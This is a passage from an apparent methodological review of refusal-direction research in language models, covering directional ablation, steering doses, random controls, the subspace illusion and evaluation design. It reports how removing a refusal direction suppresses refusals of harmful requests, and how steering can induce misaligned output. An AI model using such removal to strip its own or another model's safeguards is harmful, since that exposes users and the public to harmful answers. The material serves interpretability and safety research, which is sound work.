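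Removing the difference-in-means direction can leave most of the refusal signal in place. Suppose the first number in an activation is the signal that triggers refusal and the second is formality. Harmless requests average (0, 0) and harmful ones average (1, 3), so the difference in means, scaled to unit length, is r = (0.32, 0.95), which is mostly formality. An informally worded harmful request has the activation (1, 0). Its component along r is 0.32, and removing that component leaves (0.9, −0.3), which keeps 90% of the refusal signal.

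The confound does not cause this problem for a harmful request of typical formality, because removal takes (1, 3) to (0, 0). Removing a difference in means always makes the two class averages equal on the prompts, layer and token position used to compute it. The confound explanation therefore holds only if the formality gap is different where the test takes place. This is plausible, because the gap may differ on new prompts, at other layers and on the tokens of the answer.

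The researcher also proposed a rule for choosing between the original and whitened directions, based on the cosine between the difference in means before and after whitening. If the cosine is 0.80 or more, the experimenter keeps the original direction, and otherwise uses the whitened one. The cosine was 0.12 in Mistral, 0.54 in Gemma-2, at least 0.92 for refusal in Llama-3 and 1.00 for sycophancy. The experimenter then removes the chosen direction and accepts it only if the 95% interval for the change excludes zero on the expected side. In 22 cases, this procedure found an effective direction in all 17 that had one and flagged the other 5.

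That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researcher set the threshold using the same 22 cases. Any threshold between 0.55 and 0.92 would have sorted them identically, so the exact number did not matter here, but nobody knows what happens to a model that falls in that range. The evidence covers two behaviors and, by the researcher's count, four model families, though the table shows only three. Removal might also fail because later layers restore the signal.

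Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, also compared several directions in three models and found that removing the direction that best distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones had the least effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing it raised harmful answers from 12% to 24%, while removing the difference in means raised them to 51%.

### One layer or all of them

Deleting the component along r at one layer tests only how later layers use the component present at that layer. Suppose the component is 5 after layer 20, and layer 25 adds 4 that it computes from other parts of the activation. If the component is deleted at layer 20, it is back to 4 after layer 25, so the model may continue to refuse even if refusal depends entirely on r.

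Jalal-Kamali and Arditi and colleagues prevented this by deleting the component everywhere. That makes the test less specific, because a direction computed at layer 40 may represent something unrelated at layer 5, which the deletion also removes.

In *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) edited one layer near the middle of each of ten models, choosing the layer by inspecting the output. Editing a poorly chosen layer either had no effect or made the model write nonsense. A null result at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't need the direction.

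Dang and Ngo removed the component after the final layer, so no later layer could restore it. But an edit this late can only change the choice of words. In Gemma-2-9B, it stopped the usual opening of a refusal, but 116 of 240 answers still deflected, for example by explaining that the request was harmful. The earlier layers had evidently determined more than the first few words of the answer.

### Zero or a reference value

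Like Mueller and colleagues, Marshall and colleagues object to setting the component to zero, because typical activations lie far from the origin and the usual level of a behavior is seldom "none". They describe refusal as an affine function of the activation (a linear function plus a constant). The constant determines which value of the component corresponds to not refusing.

The problem appears when all activations share a large common part. Suppose harmless requests average (10, 0) and harmful ones (13, 4). The difference is (3, 4), so the unit direction r is (0.6, 0.8), and the average components along r are 6 for harmless requests and 11 for harmful ones. Ordinary removal subtracts the whole component, although only 5 of the 11 is related to harmfulness.

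| Method | Harmless (10, 0) becomes | Harmful (13, 4) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Set the component along r to zero | (6.4, −4.8) | (6.4, −4.8) |
| Set it to the harmless average, 6 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Take the common part out of r, then set to zero | (10, 0) | (13, 0) |

Ordinary removal moves both kinds of request to −4.8 on the second number, where their averages were 0 and 4 before. The model may never have processed such an activation, so a change in its behavior might mean that the behavior depends on r or only that the activation is abnormal.

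Marshall and colleagues' method corresponds to the second row. With m for the average harmless activation, it is

x′ = x − r(r·x) + r(r·m)

which deletes the component and puts back the amount that harmless requests normally have. The difference was dramatic in a model called Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, which is a recurrent network instead of a transformer. Ordinary removal made it output strings of digits and word fragments, while the corrected version gave fluent text. Scored on refusals alone, the gibberish would have counted as a successful removal. The harmless average isn't a perfect "off" setting either, since the team got the most consistent control from values slightly beyond the two class averages.

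The third row is Dang and Ngo's centered ablation. They first remove from r the part along the average harmless activation, which leaves (0, 1) in this example, and then ablate that remaining direction from the activations. Activations for harmless requests don't change. Those for harmful requests still differ from them by 3 along the common direction, so if the model also uses that difference to detect harmfulness, the test will miss it.

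Dang and Ngo could say exactly what removal does because they applied it after the last layer. From there the model only rescales the activation and converts it into a score for each word in its vocabulary. Apart from a positive factor that doesn't affect the ranking, the new scores are

new scores = old scores − √d × κ × f

where d is the number of entries in the activation, f is a fixed list saying how much each word's score moves, and κ is the cosine between the activation and the direction. Removal leaves a text alone only if κ is zero. In Llama-3.2-3B, κ averaged 0.32 on harmful prompts and −0.28 on harmless ones, so ordinary removal disturbed harmless prompts almost as strongly as harmful ones, in the opposite direction. Centering changed the averages to 0.58 and 0.00.

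Centering the direction changed the results in two models where ordinary removal would have misled a tester. Llama-3.2-3B still gave a stock refusal to 86% of harmful requests after ordinary removal, which would suggest that refusal hardly depends on the direction, but to only 19% when the centered direction was used. In Gemma-2-9B, half the answers collapsed into repetition after ordinary removal, compared with 1% after centering.

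Degenerate text can also distort the scores. Dang and Ngo gave 120 degenerate outputs from Gemma-2-9B to two standard safety classifiers. One rated 1.7% of them harmful and the other 98.3%, although the two agreed on fluent text. With the second classifier, the rate of harmful answers appeared to be 46 percentage points higher after ordinary removal than after centered removal, but the gap disappeared when degenerate outputs were counted as failures. Experimenters should therefore report the share of degenerate outputs separately.

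A reference value can be wrong for the place where it is applied. In Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary removal substantially rewrote 46% of answers to harmless requests, centered removal 34%, and resetting to the harmless average 73%. The last figure is high partly because Dang and Ngo measured that average at the end of the prompt but applied it while the model was writing, when the normal value is different. If different removal methods lead to different conclusions about whether a behavior depends on r, the claim should name the method.

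### Random directions can be too weak a control

Removing anything from a model's activations does some damage, so a removal test needs a comparison, usually the removal of a random direction "of equal norm". Matching the norms makes two additions equally large, but it has no effect on a removal, because the removal formula uses only unit vectors. The size of the change depends instead on how far the activations extend along the removed direction.

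In a space of d dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically 1/√d of its length. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 dimensions and a median activation length of 12.1 at layer 40, so the typical component is 12.1/90.5, or about 0.13. When Jalal-Kamali removed a random direction, the wording of 86 of the 100 responses changed, but this probably deleted much less of the activation than removing the fitted direction did. The random control therefore leaves open whether removing an equally prominent but unrelated direction would also have reduced the clarifying questions.

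*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) found that, across five sets of model representations, a direction learned from annotated scores accounted for 1.6% to 4.8% of the total variance, while random directions averaged 0.05% to 0.26%. The study therefore added a second control, a direction learned from the same data with shuffled labels. Removing this control direction left the scores largely predictable from the activations, but removing the real direction did not.

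*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its own control, which removes a random subspace of equal dimension. The comparison cannot show whether the effect is specific to the chosen subspace or would follow from removing any subspace the model uses heavily. The study also drew only one random subspace and repeated the training three times, so it measured variation in training but not between random subspaces.

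*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared three kinds of control for a direction that makes Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. The paper tested adding the direction, but the geometry applies to removal too. It adjusted each dose so that every direction disturbed unrelated text by the same amount. The real direction had an effect of 4.23 on the paper's scale.

| Control (320 draws each) | Effect that 95% of draws stayed below | Draws above 4.23 | Spread of cosines with the real direction |
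|---|---|---|---|
| Random in the whole space | 2.35 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Random among the 8 main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Same recipe, with harmful/harmless-style labels flipped at random | 4.12 | 4 | 0.58 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the cosines. Fully random directions are easy to beat because they are nearly perpendicular to the real one. Flipping the labels gives a much harder control, but many of the resulting directions still point largely the same way as the real one. All four draws that beat the real direction had cosines above 0.80 with it, so they are better described as rough copies of it than as unrelated directions that happen to work. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines along with the comparison.

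The number of random directions drawn limits how strong the conclusion can be. If k of B random directions do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). With 320 draws and none doing as well, that is 0.3%. With 20 draws it can't go below 4.8%, which is why *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), a steering study that used 20, treats its comparison as descriptive. A single random direction gives no distribution to compare with. For removal, the most informative control would be many directions that carry as much variance as r but have little to do with the behavior.

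### A direction that is readable but barely used

Removal can also show that a model barely uses information it has. *Knocked Off Course* (Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar, 2026) found a clear case while studying three robot-control models, which take in video and a written instruction and output movements that make a simulated robot follow a person. A sudden bump turns the robot, so the person may leave its view, and the robot has to turn back to recover.

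In one set of simulated buildings, a model called LightNav-0 found the person again within 20 steps 53% of the time. When a scripted controller took over and turned the robot back in the correct direction, the rate was 97%, so knowing the direction of the bump would be very useful. A linear classifier could predict that direction with 94% accuracy from LightNav-0's activations at the position where the model chooses its movement.

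To find out whether the models used it, Zlotnikov and colleagues re-rendered each scene with the bump in the opposite direction. They then copied parts of the activation from the mirrored run into the original run and measured how much of the change in turning came with them:

M = Σ sign(D) × Δ / Σ |D|

Mirroring the bump changes the robot's turn. Copying the whole activation at the decision position in the final layer reproduced 63% to 100% of this change, depending on the model and the buildings. Copying only the component along the decoded direction reproduced less than 3% at every layer where copying the whole activation had a substantial effect.

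The removal results were consistent with the earlier evidence. Deleting the decoded direction from several layers changed the share of correct turns by at most one percentage point. In LightNav-0, the share rose from 64.3% to 64.7%.

A null result like this is convincing only if an edit at that position can affect the behavior. As a positive control, the team steered along a different direction, which represents where the person is. The robot's turn changed measurably in six of the nine combinations of model and buildings, including the LightNav-0 case above. The team rightly draws no conclusion from the other three, where the turn did not change measurably.

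The result doesn't rule out that the models use the bump's direction nonlinearly or in a form spread over many dimensions. "Barely used" is more accurate than "unused" because, in a model called OmTrackVLA, removal weakened the corrective turns in two sets of buildings by about 1.5% of the turn's normal variation, although the share of correct turns hardly changed.

### When the removal test also selects the direction

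Arditi and colleagues chose each model's direction by its success in a removal test on 32 validation prompts. This procedure guarantees some apparent success, because the best of many candidates will have scored well partly by chance.

Suppose that none of 160 candidate directions affects refusal, so the model refuses each validation prompt 90% of the time whichever one the experimenter removes. If the results are independent, there is about an 85% chance that the model will refuse 24 or fewer of 32 prompts for at least one candidate. The experimenter would select that candidate and report that removing it cut refusals from 90% to 75% or lower. On new prompts, the rate would return to 90%.

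Arditi and colleagues guarded against lucky selection by using separate prompts to compute the directions, select one, and test it. Luck also couldn't explain a fall in Llama-3 8B's refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 on 100 new requests. The risk is greater for an effect of 10 or 15 points, because a search over layers and positions can produce one that size by itself.

Testing on new prompts does not remove every effect of selection. The direction that the team reported had already passed versions of the removal and addition tests. The team also dropped validation prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse, and scored candidates by the probability of a typical opening word such as "I". The procedure therefore favors directions that suppress a standard refusal to a clearly harmful request, and testing on similar requests won't show whether the direction matters for less typical ones.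 A random control should also get the same advantage from selection. The experimenter can draw 160 random directions, select the best on the validation prompts, and test that one on the new prompts.

Smaller leaks of test data are easy to overlook. Jalal-Kamali computed each direction from half of the requests but chose layer 40 after measuring how accurately a classifier could detect the behavior at different layers on all 100 requests. This probably did little harm, because accuracy was about the same from layer 36 to layer 76 and the choice did not depend on the effects of removing the direction. Choosing the layer separately within each training half would have avoided the leak.

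Whole models can serve as held-out data too. Dang and Ngo developed their account on three models. Before generating text with five others, they recorded whether they expected centering to make little difference, make removal more effective, or prevent collapse in each one. Four of the five predictions were right. The wrong one was for Gemma-2-2B, where they expected centering to make removal more effective, but it only left more of the harmless answers intact.

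## Add the direction and check that the effect is its own

Adding a direction to the activations can produce a behavior even if the model never uses that direction on ordinary prompts. In the online comparison of detection, steering and removal, every direction could steer the model, but removing some of them did not reduce the behavior.

Suppose a model refuses a request whenever h + 0.1f exceeds 1. The signal h is 0 on harmless requests and 1.2 on harmful ones, while f measures how formally the user writes and ranges from 0 to 2. Formality adds at most 0.2 to the sum, so it never changes whether the model refuses. But if an experimenter adds 15 to f, the sum rises by 1.5 and the model refuses everything, so formality would pass the usual test for a refusal direction.

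Almost any direction can pass this test at a large enough dose. If the model's decision depends on the dot product w·x for some vector w, adding a r to the activation x changes that product by a(w·r). For a random unit vector r in 4,096 dimensions, the size of w·r is typically about 1/64 of the length of w, so a random direction of the right sign would cross the decision boundary at about 64 times the dose the best direction needs. A real model is not linear, and its text may become incoherent before reaching that dose. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models this breakdown by assuming that a large push moves activations out of the region they normally occupy, where the remaining layers decode them less reliably.

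### Dose and response

A dose-response curve records the behavior at several doses, including zero and negative ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports one for refusals that come from lack of knowledge. When Qwen3-1.7B cannot answer a question, it sometimes invents an answer and sometimes refuses, usually beginning "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei added a refusal direction once, at the last token of the prompt after the final layer. The table covers 30 questions on which the model had invented an answer and 30 that it had answered correctly.

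| Dose (multiple of activation length) | Invented answers that now open like a refusal | Invented answers that become full refusals | Correct answers that stay correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0% | 10% | 93% |
| −0.3 | 3% | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 30% | 57% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% | 53% |

At the highest dose, all 30 invented answers changed to open like refusals, but only 9 became full refusals. The other 21 went on to answer the question. Doubling the dose from 0.9 to 1.8 added no full refusals. When Kazei wrote the opening words for the model and left the activations alone, about one in three answers again became a full refusal. Adding the direction apparently determines the first word, and the model then continues from it as it normally would.

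The negative doses are an easy extra check. Pushing away from refusal should not create refusals, but the largest negative dose turned 3 of the 30 invented answers into refusals, which Kazei attributes to the size of the push. Kazei also tried a direction that predicts whether an answer will be correct. Pushing either way along it had similar effects, so there was no sign that the direction controls correctness.

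Each dose also needs a coherence score. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered models with a vector derived from training on insecure code and counted an answer as misaligned only if it was both harmful and reasonably coherent. As they increased the dose, measured misalignment rose and then fell. By the time it fell, the text was breaking down, so the drop doesn't show that the models returned to good behavior.

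### Choosing a unit for the dose

The same steering coefficient can have different effects at different layers. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, point out that activations grow longer from layer to layer, so a coefficient tuned at one layer may be badly wrong at another. Scaling the coefficient by the activation's length can also cause problems. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), one model's activations were about 2.5 times as long at layer 24 as at layer 22, so the same set of coefficients changed them by about 2.5 times as much at layer 24, and the text became incoherent.

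Large doses also reduce the prompt's contribution to the activation. Vu and Nguyen note that current models rescale each activation to a standard length before it enters the attention heads and the multilayer perceptron. If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation and k times as long, rescaling shrinks the original content to 1/√(1 + k²) of its former size. This fraction is 0.96 for k = 0.3, 0.71 for k = 1 and 0.10 for k = 10. At k = 10, later layers receive mostly the added vector and very little of the user's request.

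The activation's length is still an imperfect unit, because activations may vary little along the direction being tested. A better unit is the difference between the average component along that direction on prompts that elicit the behavior and the average on prompts that don't. In the background example, this difference was 5.

### Natural size and equal-size controls

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) makes this comparison for function vectors. A function vector is a direction, built by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads, that makes a model perform a task such as translation. Shih, Winnicki and Darve gave each model ten worked examples of a task followed by a new question. The correct prompt gave each example its right answer, and the shuffled prompt matched the same answers to the wrong examples. Adding the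 function vector to the shuffled prompt should restore the right answer to the new question.

They selected one effective combination of task and layer for each model and tested it on 64 new prompts. The task was converting verbs from present to past for Qwen2.5-7B and translating English to Spanish for Llama-3.1-8B. The score is the average gain in the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, scaled so that 1 is the gain from copying the final token's activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one.

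| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct prompt's activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the function vector, shrunk to natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the function vector at full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add the prompt's own natural change, enlarged to the same size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Add the average natural change, enlarged to the same size | 0.613 | 0.085 |
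| Add another task's function vector at the same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Natural size means the length of the difference between the correct and shuffled activations at the chosen layer. The effective function vectors were 77 times that long in Qwen and 26 times in Llama, and they did almost nothing when shrunk to natural size. Copying the correct prompt's own activation at only that layer also did almost nothing, so the effective vectors were not recreating the state that the model normally reaches there.

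The last four rows test whether the effect depends on the direction. In Llama it clearly does, since the function vector scored 0.824 and no other direction of the same size scored above 0.085. In Qwen, three other directions did at least as well as the function vector, although the uncertainty is too large to rank them. A vector built for a different task worked about as well as the one built for this task.

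If the random direction had been the only comparison, the Qwen vector would have looked specific, at 0.544 against 0.175. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) relies on this kind of control and, in a single run, found no clear systematic change as the dose of a random direction rose. That result rules out an effect of size alone but not an effect shared by many related directions. Random directions can also have effects of their own, as in Llama, where one moved the model toward the wrong answer.

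Comparing a direction with random ones is less informative at high steering strengths, because random directions then change the behavior more too. Kazei first steered Gemma 2 2B with vectors 6 to 25 times as long as its activations, which turned up to 87% of invented answers into refusals. At 0.31 times the activation's length, the rate was only 30%, but two random directions of equal length produced 3% to 7%. At 0.92 times, the rate was 40%, and the random directions produced up to 20%. The smallest vector gave the clearest evidence that the direction mattered, even though its effect was the weakest.

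### Remapping the labels

Even a vector that passes the equal-size test may only promote certain output words. To check for this, Shih and colleagues kept the task the same but let the prompt assign the correct answer to either of two arbitrary labels, 0 and 1. Let g₀ be the vector's effect on the model's preference for label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is correct, and g₁ the same effect when label 1 is correct. A vector that favors the correct answer would make g₀ positive and g₁ negative. They separated two parts of the effect:

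S = (g₀ − g₁)/2, the part that follows the correct answer

T = (g₀ + g₁)/2, the part that stays with the same label

| Model | S | T | g₀ = T + S | g₁ = T − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −0.315 | −1.094 | −1.41 | −0.78 |
| Llama | −0.250 | 0.225 | −0.03 | 0.48 |

In Qwen, the vectors pushed the model toward label 1 whichever label was correct. In Llama, they had almost no effect when label 0 was correct and pushed toward label 0 when it was wrong. The models could follow the assignment without steering (93% of the time in Qwen and 70% in Llama), so the test was fair. The test rules out that the vectors carry a general signal for "correct answer", which the equal-size controls could not rule out.

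The same test would work for refusal. An experimenter could tell the model that "A" means declining and "B" means answering, and then swap the letters. Adding a direction that represents declining should make the model prefer A before the swap and B after it, while adding one that promotes particular words should not cause this change.

Shih and colleagues also constructed a case in which an edit does write a value that the model then uses. They trained a model to track a changing state through a series of moves, then flipped one bit of that state in the activations without changing the visible text. The model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly. Function-vector steering reached 64% on the first version, but it produced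 this similar behavior through a largely different internal change, since at most 13% of the change it made to the activations (measured by squared length) lay in the subspace that held the bit.

### Different vectors, same route

The effect of a steering vector has to travel through the later layers to reach the output. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced its route for refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They ran each model on the same text with and without steering, and estimated how much each connection between the model's parts contributed to the difference. Then they kept the steered values on only the most important connections, reset the others to their unsteered values, and calculated

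faithfulness = (m(kept connections) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

where m is the model's preference for the steered run's next word over the unsteered run's. About 10% of the connections (900 of 8,790 in Gemma) gave a faithfulness of 0.85.

An attention head's scores determine which earlier tokens it reads from, and its values are the information it copies from them. Holding the scores at their unsteered levels reduced the steering effect by only 9% on average, whereas holding the values at theirs reduced it by 64%. Blocking the vector's direct input to the multilayer perceptrons reduced it by 45%. Steering toward refusal therefore mostly changes what information the model moves and transforms, and hardly affects which tokens the heads read from.

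Cheng and colleagues then compared three ways of making a refusal vector: a difference in means, training on next-word prediction, and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosines of 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits (the sets of important connections) overlapped by roughly 90% or more. Each vector worked well through the circuits found for the others, while random circuits of twice the size had a faithfulness below 0.1. Kazei similarly found that three refusal directions, 50° to 81° apart, all produced the same pattern of openings and full refusals.

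Inducing refusal by adding a direction therefore does not identify it as *the* refusal direction, because many others might act through the same circuit. The model may also use a different circuit for ordinary refusals. Cheng and colleagues compared steered with unsteered runs and added the vectors at a single layer in each model, and any vector that induces refusal from that layer may have to act through much the same circuit. Finding this circuit in unsteered refusals of harmful requests would be stronger evidence that the model ordinarily uses it.

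### An average can hide opposite effects

A vector can raise the average rate of a behavior and still lower it on some prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about personality and assistant behavior. On some questions steering had the opposite of the intended effect, and the share of such questions varied by behavior.

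Braun found two warning signs that an experimenter can check before steering. One is a wide overlap between the components of positive and negative examples along the direction. The other is disagreement among the individual differences whose average is the steering vector. For each pair of prompts, let Δᵢ be the difference between the two activations, and let d be the average of all the Δᵢ. A simple measure of their agreement is

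agreement = length of d / average length of the Δᵢ

This equals the average cosine between the Δᵢ and d, with longer differences counting for more. It is 1 if all the differences point the same way and close to 0 if they mostly cancel. Higher agreement was associated with larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

These results come from an older model answering multiple-choice questions, so they may not carry over to free-form refusals. Any report on a steering experiment should still give the share of prompts on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

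### The subspace illusion

Problems can remain even with natural doses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a direction that passes both removal and replacement although the model's normal computation appears to bypass it. The paper's example is a tiny network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output is always x. Let x be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and let the output be the strength of refusal.

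The first hidden number, along the direction u₁, varies with the request but has no effect on the output. The second, along u₂, affects the output but is always 0. The third carries the signal. Now consider the direction

v = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 = (0.71, 0.71, 0)

The harmful request has a component of 0.71 along v, and the harmless one has 0. Raising the harmless request's component to 0.71 adds 0.71 × v = (0.5, 0.5, 0). Removing v from the harmful request subtracts the same vector.

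| Experiment | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Harmful request | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Harmless request, v given its harmful value | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 |
| Harmful request, v removed | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 |
| Harmful request, u₁ removed | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Harmful request, u₂ removed | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |

Each intervention on v shifts the second number by 0.5, up or down, which changes the output by twice as much. By these tests, v mediates the whole effect, even though removing u₁ or u₂ separately does nothing. The variation along u₁ determines the size of the shift, and the shift changes the output through u₂.

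Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and breaks off just as John is giving something to someone, the model continues with "Mary", using information about which name came first. The researchers searched for a direction that carries this information, once inside a multilayer perceptron that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and once in the residual stream. The scores show how much of the model's preference for the right name disappears when they replace the component along that direction. A score above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

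| What they replaced | Inside the perceptron | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later computation can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

All three replacements worked in the residual stream. Inside the perceptron, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and replacing the entire activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The researchers could also find a direction with a stronger effect after filling the perceptron with random weights, so the search can succeed in a layer that has learned nothing.

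### The reply, and how to tell the cases apart

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test for an illusion also flags genuine mediators. In the tiny network, the third hidden number is supposed to be the genuine mediator. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a part that cannot affect the output, and deleting that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has only 20% of the original effect.

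By the same calculation, v keeps 40%, more than the supposedly real direction. If the experimenter first rescales the shortened directions to length one, as Makelov and colleagues did in practice, both keep 100%. Neither version of the check distinguishes the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden numbers swaps v and the third direction, so the example alone doesn't show which one is real. They rely instead on the known boundaries between the parts of a real model, and on earlier evidence that most parts play no role in a given task.

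Wu and colleagues also object to the scores, because a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a 50% effect even though the answer stays the same. The direction in the residual stream changed the answer in 74.8% of cases, but the one inside the perceptron did so in only 4.2%, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their score in the original paper, arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, so half of the preference is a lot for a single part. Wu and colleagues are more persuasive about a separate experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction should have to work on facts not used to fit it.

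The two teams nevertheless agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got 70% in the residual stream and 4% inside the perceptron. An experimenter can distinguish the cases by measuring how much activations vary along each part of the direction, testing the parts separately, replacing the whole activation, and trying new prompts.

Refusal experiments usually intervene on the residual stream, where the problem is less likely because all the information at a token position passes through it. Using a difference in means also helps when the average along u₂ is the same for harmful and harmless requests, because subtracting the averages then leaves nothing along u₂. In the tiny network, the resulting direction is (1, 0, 1)/√2, which includes the useless u₁ and the real signal but none of u₂.

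Directions found by optimizing for an effect lack this protection. Kazei's optimized direction worked at lower doses than the one from the classifier, but it had little in common with the directions computed from the model's natural activations. An experimenter can split such a direction into a part along the difference in means and a perpendicular remainder, then add each separately. Harmful and harmless requests have the same average component along the remainder. If adding the remainder alone produces refusals, it works through something that does not, on average, distinguish the two kinds of request.

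## Check the range of prompts and the side effects

An intervention on a direction can have a large effect on one set of prompts and none on another. An experimenter can check both completeness and specificity with one evaluation set that includes prompts on which the behavior should change and prompts on which it should not.

### Building the evaluation set

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, reported distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal. It sorted prompts into four pools, based on whether a model should refuse the request and whether the unmodified model does. Each pool has its own predicted result in a removal test.

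| Request | Unmodified model refuses | Unmodified model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model should refuse | Refusals should stop | No refusals to remove |
| Model should answer | Depends on the claim | Answers should stay the same |

If the direction is supposed to mediate every refusal, removing it should also stop mistaken refusals of harmless requests. If it mediates only refusals of harmful requests, the mistaken ones should continue. The experimenter has to choose between these predictions before the test, because otherwise either result could count as a success.

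In Gemma-2-9B, the refusal direction depends heavily on which prompts are compared. The usual comparison is between harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers. Comparing refused with answered requests among only the harmless ones gives a very different direction, with a cosine of only about 0.10 between the two. The comparison within harmless requests comes closer to isolating refusal, so the usual direction may reflect harmfulness more than refusal.

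Leaving out a pool of prompts can make a result meaningless. In one removal experiment by Joad and colleagues, the harmless prompts were ones that Gemma had already answered. There were no mistaken refusals to begin with, so the reported drop to nearly zero doesn't show that the removal reduced them.

Old labels are also a poor baseline. If they still held, the unmodified model would refuse half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones in a balanced four-pool set. In one series of runs, an unmodified Llama model refused 44% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the harmless ones. The study doesn't explain the gap, but mistaken refusals are often borderline cases, and the model could easily comply on another run. An experimenter should rerun the unmodified model alongside the modified one.

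Within each pool, the prompts should vary in every respect that might matter.

| What to vary | Example | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Weapons, fraud, a task the model can't do | The direction stands for one topic |
| Format | Open question, multiple choice, tool call | Refusal works differently in another format |
| Language | English, Korean, Yoruba | The direction depends on English wording |
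| System prompt | None, default, strict | The effect depends on the instructions |
| Length | One line, several pages | The direction partly measures length |
| Near miss | "How can I annihilate the bed bugs in my house?" | The direction stands for alarming words |
| Unrelated ability | Translation, a long calculation | The intervention damages the model |

System prompts belong on this list because Llama-2's default prompt prevented most harmful answers even after removal.

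Near misses work best when each is paired with a harmful request. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) wrote a harmless counterpart for each of 385 harmful requests, had human reviewers check that it matched in sentence structure and length, and then translated the pairs to cover 18 languages. The models they tested refused far less in languages with little training data, although in many of these a classifier could still detect harmfulness from the activations. Where refusals are already rare, removing the direction can't reduce them much, so a fall from 5% to 4% in one language doesn't show that refusal in that language doesn't depend on the direction.

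Averages can hide a category that doesn't move at all, as in this invented example.

| Kind of request | Prompts | Refusals before removal | Refusals after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| Fraud | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| Malware | 40 | 38 | 1 |
| Medical advice | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| All | 200 | 192 | 23 |

Removal eliminates 88% of the refusals overall but none of the 18 about medical advice. Giving each category equal weight lowers the average to 73%, which could still be read as a success. Even a sample of 18 is informative, because if removal stopped more than about 15% of medical-advice refusals, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing none stop. A report should therefore list every category with its count.

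### Eleven kinds of refusal

The 11 sets of prompts that Joad and colleagues built go well beyond harmful requests. Some ask for things a text model can't do, such as transcribing a recording. Others treat the model as a person ("Why did you hit me?"), leave out necessary information, or have no definite answer. Six sets cover content policy, including hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. The last set comes from XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that resemble them.

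For each set, the team computed a difference in means in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, using 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 that it should answer. In Gemma, the cosine between two of these directions ranged from 0.92 (hate speech and crime) to −0.06 (XSTest and incomplete requests). Sampling noise can't explain such differences, because directions computed from separate samples of the same kind had average cosines above 0.95. Subject matter isn't an obvious explanation either, since every set covers many subjects, and politics and law appear in all 11.

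Adding any of these directions made the models refuse more. The team tested four strengths in Gemma, using 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer. The ranges cover all 11 directions.

| Dose, relative to the weakest | Refusals when it should refuse | Refusals when it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89–97% | 20–29% |
| 3 | 91–99% | 38–82% |
| 6 | 94–100% | 47–100% |
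| 10 | 98–100% | 88–100% |

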